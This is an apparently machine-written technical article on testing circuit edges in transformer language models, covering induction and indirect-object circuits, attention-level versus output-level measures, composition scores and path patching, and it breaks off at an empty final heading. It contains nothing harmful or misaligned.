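# Testing circuit edges in transformers by intervention: attention measures and output measures

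## What a circuit edge is and what it claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. It mostly studies transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. A circuit is a subgraph of a transformer's computation that its proposers claim produces a given behaviour. Its nodes are parts of the model, and its edges are the connections that carry one part's output into a later part's input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines circuits in much the same terms.

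Researchers test an edge by intervention, which means disturbing the connection while the model runs and recording what changes, either in the receiving component's attention or in the model's prediction. These two measures can disagree. Most of the founding experiments were done between 2021 and 2024 on small models, especially GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### From tokens to a prediction

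A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "Dursley" becomes "Durs" and "ley". For every token position the model keeps a running vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, which researchers call the residual stream. In GPT-2 it starts out as an embedding of the token plus an embedding of its position. Each layer then adds to it. A layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs compute something from the current stream, and the model adds the result back in without overwriting what was there. The stream at position $i$, on entering some layer, is therefore exactly a sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as

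$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i).$$

Here $t_i$ is the token, $c$ runs over all the components in earlier layers, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever component $c$ wrote at position $i$.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the next-token probabilities.

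### What an attention head computes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separated an attention head's work into two steps, and circuit research has relied on that separation since.

The query-key step determines where the head looks. The head multiplies the stream at the current position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The attention score for looking from $i$ to $j$ is their scaled dot product,

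$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small. A softmax over $j$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one.

The output-value step determines what the head writes:

$$\Delta(i) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j.$$

The matrix $W_V$ extracts a value from position $j$, and $W_O$ writes it to the residual stream at position $i$. Only the attention weights $A_{ij}$ connect the two steps. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, saves every attention pattern, and runs it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has attention heads but no MLPs, and we ignore normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in computing the attention patterns.

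### How one head feeds another

The vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ in these formulas are sums over earlier components, so an earlier head's output is already inside them. It can enter a later head's query, its key or its value, and Elhage and colleagues call the three cases Q-, K- and V-composition. Call the earlier head the sender and the later one the receiver. Wang works out what the sender does to the receiver's attention score by writing the stream as $\bar{x} + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the sender's contribution and $\bar{x}$ is everything else. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ taken from the receiver,

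$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \bar{x}_i^\top M \bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^\top M \Delta_j + \Delta_i^\top M \bar{x}_j + \Delta_i^\top M \Delta_j.$$

The sender enters through the key in the term $\bar{x}_i^\top M \Delta_j$, through the query in $\Delta_i^\top M \bar{x}_j$, and through both in the last term. Wang proves that the last term is zero whenever the weights block either one-sided route, so it doesn't need a separate kind of edge.

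A sender that feeds a receiver's query or key changes which positions the receiver attends to, while a sender that feeds its value changes what information the receiver moves without affecting its attention. Elhage and colleagues treat two heads joined through a value as one "virtual" head, because moving information in two steps can be described as one move, but heads joined through a query or key can't be combined this way.

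An edge can also join distant layers, because the output of a head in layer 3 remains a separate term in the sum that layer 9 reads. In a plain layered network, layer 3 can affect layer 9 only through layers 4 to 8. A transformer layer in between can cancel the head's term by adding its negative, but that negative is a separate term from another sender. Multiplying the sender's output matrix by one of the receiver's input matrices gives a fixed set of weights between the two, however many layers separate them. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave additivity as the reason for drawing edges between non-adjacent layers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the same kind of graph for Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.

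Before a head or MLP reads the stream, the model normalises it by dividing it by a number that depends on the whole vector. For a fixed input that number is constant and, as Barez and colleagues explain, only reweights the terms. But an intervention that removes a term changes the number, which slightly rescales all the other terms.

In newer architectures, attention heads can share keys. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 sets of key and value matrices. Disturbing one key therefore affects four heads at once, while disturbing one query affects only one.

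GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs with the sender in an earlier layer. Each receiver has three inputs, so there are 28,512 candidate edges between heads alone. The total depends on how finely the model is divided into nodes. For a small transformer with two attention blocks, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 edges, or 23 when the queries and keys have their own nodes. Wang ranked GPT-2's candidates by how closely the directions the sender writes to match those the receiver reads from, and identified 1,051 as exceptional. This ranking is computed from the weights, without running any text through the model. It shows which connections the model could use, but Wang says explicitly that it does not show which ones carry anything on a given input.

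### Two circuits

The induction circuit is the simplest and best-studied case. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if B followed A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B when A appears again. Conmy and colleagues use the prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which a model should continue with "ley".

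In the textbook account, two heads together predict "ley" after the second "Durs". At the position of the first "ley", a previous-token head attends one step back, to "Durs", and writes into the residual stream at "ley" a record that "Durs" came before. A later head, the induction head, attends from the end of the prompt, where the current token is the second "Durs". Its query matches keys at positions preceded by "Durs", and the key at "ley" contains what the previous-token head wrote there. The induction head therefore attends to "ley" and copies it, raising the logit of "ley". If the current token has not occurred earlier, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found attend to the first token of the text and have almost no effect.

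Elhage and colleagues found this minimal version in a two-layer model without MLPs. A software bug had distorted their composition diagram. The later correction kept the connection from the previous-token head into the keys, but showed that two of the induction heads also take input from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The other running example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit of 26 heads for this task. At the end of the circuit, name mover heads attend from the final "to" back to a name and copy it into the prediction. Earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), attend to the second "John" and write into the name movers' queries, which steers the name movers to Mary and away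 from John. The main edge in this circuit therefore runs into a query, whereas the one in the induction circuit runs into a key.

A circuit edge is different from an attention link, which joins two token positions within one head. The attention map of the previous-token head shows such a link from "ley" back to "Durs". The edge from the previous-token head to the induction head joins two heads at one position, "ley", where the earlier head wrote and the later head reads. No attention map shows this edge. Elhage and colleagues make the related point that someone who looked only at attention patterns would badly misread the role of the previous-token head, because its own pattern doesn't show that another head depends on it.

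An edge is also different from a node. A head in GPT-2's first layer can feed the MLPs, the logits and 132 later heads, each through three inputs. Switching the head off disturbs all of these connections at once, so the result shows whether the head matters but not which connection does. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) raises the converse problem. A head may write almost nothing useful directly to the logits and still matter a great deal, because a later head that does write the answer depends on it to determine where to attend.

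A claim about an edge can also be false when the claims about both its nodes are true. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads as heads that show the expected attention and copying behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. This definition doesn't specify what feeds the head. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head in models, such as GPT-2, whose residual stream contains position embeddings. An earlier head attends to the previous "Durs" and passes on its position, which the later head uses in its query to attend one position further along. The later head's attention pattern would be the same, but the edge would run into its query instead of its key.

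Researchers also define edges differently. Conmy and colleagues treat MLPs as nodes, so a route from one head to another through an MLP counts as a mediated effect made of two edges. Wang and colleagues count such a route as part of the direct connection between the heads, and exclude only routes through other heads. Two studies can therefore test the edge from one head to another but intervene on different sets of paths.

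### Three claims in one edge

Saying that the previous-token head feeds the induction head's key makes three claims. First, the previous-token head (the sender) adds a record at "ley" that "Durs" came before. Second, the induction head (the receiver) uses that record, so its key and its attention would differ without it. Third, the model's behaviour depends on that use, so without it the model would predict "ley" less confidently.

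Any of these can be true without the next. For example, information may be present in the stream without being read. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that is only represented from information that later computation uses, and recommends removing or changing the information to see whether anything downstream changes. Training a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors) to recover the information can show only that it is present, not that the model uses it.

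A model can also use an edge without depending on it much. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), three components in the same layer shifted an internal readout of a concept by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the model's behaviour differed by a factor of 7.4. The readout was not attention, and the result comes from 80 trials with a single pairing of concepts, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The result still suggests that the size of an internal change can be a poor guide to the size of its effect on behaviour.

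An attention-level measure, taken from the receiver's attention scores or weights, gives evidence about whether the receiver uses what the edge carries. If disturbing the edge moves the induction head's attention off "ley", the head was using what came along that edge. This works only for edges into queries and keys. Values play no part in the attention scores, so disturbing an edge into a value cannot change the receiver's attention, and the absence of a change is not evidence against the edge. Even when attention does change, the prediction may not, because later components might not read what the head writes.

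An output-level measure, taken from the logits, the probabilities or the loss (a penalty for giving the correct token low probability), provides evidence about dependence. It can also support the claim of use if the intervention altered only this edge, because the change could then reach the output only through the receiver. The output alone doesn't show whether the receiver attended to a different position or moved different information from the same one. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the receiver may not have responded to the sender, or it may have responded and later components compensated for the change.

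Neither measure by itself identifies what the sender wrote. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes this point about whole heads, where damage after a removal shows that the model depended on the head but not what information the head carried. The same applies to edges. For example, Wang and colleagues disturb the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers by replacing what the S-inhibition heads write with what they write on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. This changes both which names occur and whether any name occurs twice. If the name movers then attend less to "Mary", and the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrinks, the edge has passed both kinds of test, but the sender could have written either "the repeated name is John" or "the repeated name is the one in that position". Telling these apart requires a replacement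 sentence that changes one and keeps the other.

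## What attention-level measures record

### Attention maps

The simplest evidence about a head's attention is an attention map, a grid in which the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ shows the weight $A_{ij}$ that position $i$ gives to position $j$. On repeated text, an induction head produces a diagonal stripe because each token in the repeat attends to the token that followed its first occurrence. Elhage and colleagues preferred to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position. When nothing in the text matches, many heads put their weight on a default position such as the first token, where the value vector is small, so the plain map makes these heads appear to move more information than they do.

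Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether an attention map explains a model's prediction, in the sense that the model gave its answer because it attended to a certain word. They used recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then use a single attention layer to average their internal states into one vector. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

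For a recurrent network on film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change at each word) averaged only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same ordering of words. The correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65, probably because a recurrent network's state at one word already contains information about its neighbours, so attending to a position isn't the same as attending to the word there. Transformers have the same problem, since earlier heads have already moved information between positions.

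Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative attention weights that gave the same output. For one review that the network judged negative, its attention was mostly on "waste", but they found that weights concentrated on other words, such as "was", gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of only 0.006.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. A typical film review has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to a single number, so many different weightings are bound to give the same output. The model's own weights can still be relevant when another explanation exists.

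Their experiments support this, though unevenly. They first retrained the network with its attention fixed to be uniform. On one news task, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.960 with uniform attention and 0.964 with learned attention. When learned attention adds so little, shuffling the weights will have little effect, whatever role attention plays in other tasks. On a task of recognising diabetes in hospital records, the difference was larger, with scores of 0.706 for uniform attention and 0.775 for learned attention.

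One experiment used fixed attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the weights the original network had learned, 0.863 with uniform weights, and only 0.700 with adversarial weights, which came from a network trained to make similar predictions while attending differently. But on an anaemia task, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals.

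*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes that text classification was a poor setting for this debate, because translation systems get much worse when their attention is uniform. It also cites an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while holding all other variables fixed. This seems too strong for a transformer, since a researcher can overwrite one head's attention weights without changing anything computed before them, and the changes that follow are the effect to be measured. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that, for transformers, the formal objections to attention as explanation are mistaken and the effective part of an attention matrix has a causal role in predictions that require context.

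The debate about attention was over whether attending to a position affects the output. Even if it always did, an attention map would not be enough to support a claim about an edge into a query or key. Such a claim is about why the head attends to that position, and the map contains no information about that.

### Pattern scores

A pattern score reduces the map to one number per head, so that researchers can compare every head in a model. For the induction score they take $N$ random tokens, repeat the sequence once, and run the model on all $2N$ tokens. The token at position $i$ in the second copy first occurred at $i-N$, so the token that followed it is at $i-N+1$. The score is the average attention to that position. If $k$ is a token's place within the second copy, so that $i = N + k$, this is

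$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1}.$$

Random tokens matter here because the model can't predict them from ordinary word order. The previous-token score is simpler. On a text of length $L$ it is the average attention from each position to the one before:

$$P = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=2}^{L} A_{i,\,i-1}.$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, but chance level is above 0. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, calculate that a head with uniform attention has an induction score of about $(\ln 2)/N$, or 0.0007 for a thousand tokens. The scores also depend on the details of the test sequence. Olsson and colleagues mistakenly left out the usual start-of-text token in one test, and note that some heads that match prefixes on real text can get anomalously low scores without it.

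In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) computed induction scores with $N = 1000$ for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average scores for the base models ranged from 0.26 for Qwen2.5 to 0.54 for Mistral, and most heads within a model had similar scores. In these models, the score is therefore better for ranking heads than for identifying a small, distinct class of them.

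A higher average induction score doesn't necessarily mean that a model does more induction. Bajaj and colleagues gave each model 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them. Instruction-tuned Qwen favoured the word that had followed it the first time, while Llama 3.1 showed almost no such preference despite a higher average score. Ranking heads by their induction scores did identify heads that matter for this preference, at least in the models where it was clear. Removing the 100 top-scoring heads sharply reduced the preference, while removing 100 heads from outside the top 300 often increased it.

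The induction score measures only the attention half of what Olsson and colleagues require of an induction head, so a head could have a high score and copy nothing. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted Wikipedia text by replacing or shuffling tokens, then restored each GPT-2 head's original output in turn and measured how much of the lost predictive accuracy returned. Across the model's 144 heads, the induction score correlated at 0.57 (replacement) and 0.61 (shuffling) with how much more diffuse a head's attention became, but at −0.15 and −0.02 with recovered accuracy. A score for copying, computed from the output-value matrices, correlated with recovered accuracy at 0.74 and 0.60.

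The induction score tracked another attention-level measure but barely predicted an output-level one. Chan and colleagues call these correlations descriptive, and induction heads have less to do on ordinary text than on a repeated sequence, so the result shouldn't count heavily against the score when it is used on repeated sequences.

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis describes a more direct check by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In two-layer models, they overwrote a head's attention with the pattern that theory predicts and measured how much of the difference in loss between the intact and ablated models this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on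 two preceding tokens added another 10%. This is good evidence that the predicted patterns account for most of what these heads do. It doesn't test the edge between them, because a head whose attention has been overwritten no longer uses its queries and keys.

### An edge argued from patterns

Researchers sometimes argue for an edge from attention patterns alone. In Gonon and colleagues' benchmark, the model reads a sequence of random vectors, the last of which is correlated with one earlier vector at an unknown position. The model must output a transformed copy of the vector that follows that earlier vector. The vectors are otherwise independent, so there is nothing to memorise.

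Gonon and colleagues trained small transformers on this task and tracked the highest previous-token score and the highest induction score of any head. Both stayed near chance, then rose almost to 1 exactly when the loss fell. In a two-layer model with the Llama 3 architecture, the previous-token heads were all in the first layer and the induction heads in the second. Models with 2 to 32 layers solved the task, but one-layer models never did. Gonon and colleagues conclude that the previous-token heads feed the induction heads. They validate this mechanism with scores, attention maps and layer order, but did not ablate any heads or edges.

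For the two-layer model, the inference is still fairly strong. The induction head has to select a position based on the token before it, and the key at that position can contain information about that token only if a first-layer head put it there. In the known alternative, an earlier head passes on the position of the match through the query, but this requires position embeddings in the residual stream, which Llama 3 doesn't have.

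The argument by elimination is much weaker in a model with 32 layers of nine heads each, because many heads could supply the information. Two high maxima somewhere in such a model don't show that the two heads in question are connected. Even in the small model, elimination shows only that some first-layer head must supply the information, not how much each of the nine heads contributes.

### Composition scores

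Elhage and colleagues looked for connections in the weights instead. Write $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ for the sender's output-value matrix and, as before, $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the receiver's query-key matrix. Their score for composition through the key is

$$C_K = \frac{\lVert M W_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert M\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Replacing $M$ by its transpose gives the score for the query, and replacing it by the receiver's own output-value matrix gives the score for the value.

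The denominator prevents two heads from scoring high merely because their weights are large, so the score measures alignment. If we break both matrices into their singular vectors, $C_K^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions the sender can write and the directions the receiver's key can read. The forum post *formalizing composition* analyses the measure in these terms. Two unrelated matrices still score about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ in a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

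A bug that distorted the composition diagram in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" shows how easily a score based on a matrix norm can measure something else. The code reordered the matrix product before taking its Frobenius norm. Reordering preserves the product's eigenvalues but changes this norm, and the faulty score happened to respond very strongly to the induction connection while filtering out other kinds of composition.

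Even a correct composition score doesn't take the input into account. It weights each direction by how strongly the matrices amplify it, whether or not any text produces activity in that direction. It also doesn't depend on where the sender attends. A previous-token head and a head that always attends to the first token would get the same score if their output-value matrices were the same, although only the previous-token head could supply the information an induction head uses. Norms are never negative, so the score can't distinguish a connection that increases attention to a position from one that reduces it. Elhage and colleagues had to examine eigenvalues to establish that the induction connection increases attention. A high composition score, like a high place in Wang's ranking of GPT-2's connections, is a reason to test an edge.

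### Splitting an attention score by its sources

To find out what a connection contributes on a given prompt, one can carry the earlier expansion of the attention score further and give every component its own terms. Leaving normalisation aside,

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \Delta_a(i)^\top M\, \Delta_b(j),$$

where $a$ and $b$ run over everything written to the stream before the receiver, embeddings included. Each term belongs to one sender on the query side and one on the key side. For the induction head at the end of "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the textbook account predicts a large term that pairs the embedding of "Durs" in the query with the previous-token head's output in the key at "ley". Unlike a composition score, this expansion has a sign and depends on the text.

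It names the sender but leaves the content of the message unclear. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, made the opposite choice. Working at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, they split the stream into features with a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that they train to approximate each stream vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary, and they label each direction by the kind of text on which it is active. If feature $f$ has direction $v_f$ and strength $a_f(i)$ at position $i$, the pair $(f, g)$ contributes

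$$a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\; v_f^\top M\, v_g$$

to the score. They call these terms QK attributions. Together with terms for a constant bias and for whatever the features fail to reconstruct, they add up to the score. (Other work, on the indirect object circuit, splits the score along singular vectors.)

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method froze the attention patterns, so it could show only that information had moved from "Sally" to the end of the prompt. Using QK attributions, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had copied "Aunt" onto the first "Sally", and the largest terms in their attention scores paired a "first name" feature in the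 query with a "title preceding name" feature in the key. These earlier heads act as previous-token heads in this prompt, but they seem to use content as well as position.

A longer prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue" produced two separate matches in parallel. One was the textbook induction match, in which a feature for "Mary" in the query interacted with a "token after Mary" feature in the key. In the other, which isn't part of the textbook account, features for names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. Interactions between the two pairs of features were weak.

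Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that attributing attention scores to features has limits. Many models, including the Llama family, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so part of the score comes from information that isn't in the residual stream. The reconstruction error can also be large enough to hide the answer, as it was when they tried to trace how the model recognises the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Several heads and MLPs may have contributed to a feature, so identifying the feature doesn't identify a single component that sent the information. Finally, the attributions divide up a score that the model has already computed. They don't establish whether the attention would change if one of the terms were absent, partly because the scores still pass through a softmax.

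### From scores to weights

The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a sender that adds the same amount to every position's score leaves the attention weights unchanged. The relevant quantity is therefore the gap between the attended position's score and the scores of the other positions.

Suppose a head attends to only two positions, whose scores differ by 12. The higher-scoring position gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-12})$, or about 0.99999. If removing an edge halves the gap to 6, the weight falls only to about 0.9975. Someone who recorded only weights would conclude that the edge hardly matters, although it supplied half of the score gap. If a second edge supplied the other half, removing it alone would lower the weight by the same small amount, but removing both would lower it to 0.5.

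The number of competitors changes the picture completely. The last column below assumes 999 of them, all with the same score.

| Score gap | Weight, 2 positions | Weight, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.994 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.288 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The same intervention on an edge could thus seem to have a negligible effect on a short prompt and a large one on a long prompt. Attention scores make the comparison fairer, but they can exaggerate the effect because they change the receiver's output only through the attention weights. For example, a drop from 12 to 6 in the score difference between two positions is a large change in scores that barely changes the head's output. It therefore makes sense to record both scores and weights.

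Saturation also distorts the results of gradient-based methods. With two positions, the slope of the weight with respect to the gap is $A(1-A)$, which is about 0.000006 at a gap of 12. Elhage and colleagues warned that a gradient method could therefore give almost no credit to the token before the one an induction head attends to, even though that earlier token determines where the head attends. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients they compared with attention, so those gradients avoid this particular problem.

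### Attention after an intervention

The strongest attention-level evidence comes from intervention. A researcher records the receiver's scores and weights in a normal run, then removes or replaces the sender's contribution to the receiver's query or key, runs the model again, and compares the scores and weights from the two runs.

Kamath and colleagues ran similar tests on their feature pairs. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, they had found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, while others do so when they clash. They weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads only. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Because the experiment measured both attention and output, it is much better evidence than the attributions alone. It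 shows that where these heads attend depends on colour information. It does not identify which earlier component supplied that information, because they edited a feature of the residual stream rather than a single sender's output.

In the aunt example, weakening the "name of aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of selected heads made the model predict generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". This effect required intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When the attention of all other heads was frozen, fewer than half as many were enough, perhaps because later heads otherwise start attending to make up for the loss. Such compensation is one reason attention measures and output measures can give different results.

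Attention-level measures also take little compute. Composition scores require no text, and a single run on a repeated sequence gives an induction score for every head, so these measures are a sensible way to choose which of thousands of candidate edges to test. After an intervention, they identify the receiving head. If ablating the previous-token head makes "ley" less likely, any number of later heads could be responsible, and their attention patterns show which of them attended to different positions. On a path of several edges, the attention patterns of the heads along it show how far the effect of the intervention reached.

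Attention-level measures cannot test an edge into a value, because such an edge has no effect on the receiver's attention. A map that multiplies the attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors can register an intervention on the edge only if those lengths change, so it does not show a change in direction alone. A later head may attend differently because of what the receiver now writes, but that is evidence about the later head's own query or key. Testing the value edge requires measuring the receiver's output vector or the model's prediction.

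## How to intervene on a single edge

To test an edge, a researcher has to change what one component reads from another and leave everything else alone. The previous-token head adds its output to the residual stream only once, so changing the output there affects all the head's outgoing edges together. The researcher can instead make the change where the induction head reads, by computing what its key would have been if the previous-token head had written something else and putting that key into an otherwise normal run.

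### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced this method under the name path patching. It needs two prompts of equal length. For example, the original could be "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The counterfactual replaces the first "Durs" with another token, such as "Wes", giving "Vernon Wesley and Petunia Durs" (assuming the tokeniser also splits "Wesley" before "ley"). The token "ley" is then at the same position $j$ in both prompts, but the token before it differs.

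1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store what the previous-token head writes at "ley". Call it $\Delta'(j)$. It should be a record that "Wes" came before.
2. Run the model on the original prompt. Store the output of every head, including the previous-token head's original output $\Delta(j)$, and note the induction head's attention and the logits.
3. Make a second version of the residual stream at "ley", for the induction head's key only, by exchanging one term of the sum: $\tilde{x}_j = x_j - \Delta(j) + \Delta'(j)$. Keep every other head's output at its stored original value.
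4. Normalise $\tilde{x}_j$ and multiply it by the induction head's matrix $W_K$. The result is the patched key.
5. Run the model on the original prompt once more and overwrite the induction head's key at "ley" with the patched one. Leave its queries and values alone. Let the model compute the head's new attention scores, its output and all later layers as usual.
6. Compare the induction head's attention to "ley", and the logit of "ley", with the values from step 2.
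7. Repeat with many pairs of prompts and average.

Step 3 keeps the other heads at their stored values because some of them may lie between the two heads. Otherwise, the change in the previous-token head could alter a head in a middle layer, which could then alter the key, and the test would cover more than one edge. Components after the receiver must be free to respond, however, because their response is how the edge affects the prediction.

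Wang and colleagues found the previous-token heads of the indirect object circuit by testing which heads had an effect through the induction heads' keys. They averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. In step 3, they let the model recompute any MLPs between the two heads. Keeping those MLPs at their stored values as well would test an edge in the narrower sense used by Conmy and colleagues.

The same steps test an edge into a value, with $W_V$ in place of $W_K$. For an edge into a query, the exchange takes place at the position from which the receiver attends, here the final "Durs". If $m$ is the chosen readout, $x$ the original prompt and $\tilde{h}_e$ the replacement for what travels along edge $e$, Barez and colleagues define the effect of the edge as

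$$\text{effect}(e) = m(x) - m\big(x \text{ with } e \leftarrow \tilde{h}_e\big).$$

They have measures of the output in mind, but $m$ can just as well be the induction head's attention to "ley".

### What to put in place of the original

The simplest replacement is zero, which requires no counterfactual prompt. It removes everything the sender wrote, including any part of its output that is the same on every text. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Zero ablation can therefore have an effect even when the receiver uses only this offset and none of the information that varies between texts. The researchers also found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice.

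Mean ablation uses the sender's average output over a set of texts. This removes what varies across the texts and preserves what they have in common. Every sentence in the indirect object task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would preserve the signal that a name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit has to detect. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over similar sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged within one sentence template at a time to preserve grammatical information, because the same position can hold a subject in one template and a verb in another.

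Other researchers use "mean ablation" more loosely. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, replaced a head's output with its mean over all token positions in 80 items, which also removes positional and grammatical information. Bajaj and colleagues set an ablated head's attention scores to their mean. If this happens before the softmax, the head attends equally to every position and still outputs an average of their contents. Two studies that report "mean ablation" may thus have removed quite different things.

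A third choice is the sender's output on another input, as in the procedure above. This removes only the information that differs between the two prompts, but it also adds information. The patched key now encodes that "Wes" came before, whereas a zeroed contribution would encode nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this option for most purposes because it lets the researcher choose which information to change and tends to keep activations closer to those the model produces on real text. Unnatural activations are a risk with every kind of ablation and need their own controls. An older variant creates the counterfactual by adding random noise to the token embeddings. It has fallen out of use, partly because its success depends on the noise level. With slightly too little noise, the model still gives the right answer.

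### The counterfactual sets the question

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components handle the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows which components handle the prompt's language, and may not affect recall of the fact. Neither experiment would find a component that only registers that the answer should be a place, since all three prompts call for a place.

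In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues showed the same dependence by experiment. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with a number from 0 to 100 in place of [N]. The model usually continues with a second, somewhat larger number, as if completing a range. They intervened on each of the model's 144 attention heads in two ways. The first replaced the head's output with its output on the same prompt with a different number. The second used its output on the prompt with the number corrupted by random noise.

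Heads 5.6 and 6.1 (layer 5, head 6 and layer 6, head 1, counting from zero) responded differently to the two treatments. The table shows the probability that the model continues with a number of any kind, which was 88.1% without intervention.

| Heads changed | Noise-corrupted number | Another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that these two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. The pattern fits, since noise removes that information while substituting another number preserves it, but the effects of single heads are only a few percentage points. A researcher looking for heads that use the number's value would want to exclude these two, and using another number as the counterfactual almost completely excludes 6.1.

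The result for head 5.6 is less clear. Giving it another number still shifted the model's whole next-token distribution by a KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two distributions) of 0.011, compared with 0.025 for noise. The shift in the model's number prediction alone was slightly larger with another number (0.008) than with noise (0.006). The head probably also carries a little information about the value.

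For the induction edge, the counterfactual "Wesley" tests whether the key depends on which token came before "ley". One could instead keep "Dursley" and change "Vernon" to another name. If the previous-token head attends only one step back, its output at "ley", the attention and the prediction should all barely change. A large effect would mean that the edge also carries information from further back. Heimersheim and Nanda advise small changes like these when exploring a model. To confirm a complete circuit, they advise prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, because a component that handles something constant across the prompts will seem irrelevant.

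### Giving every path its own input

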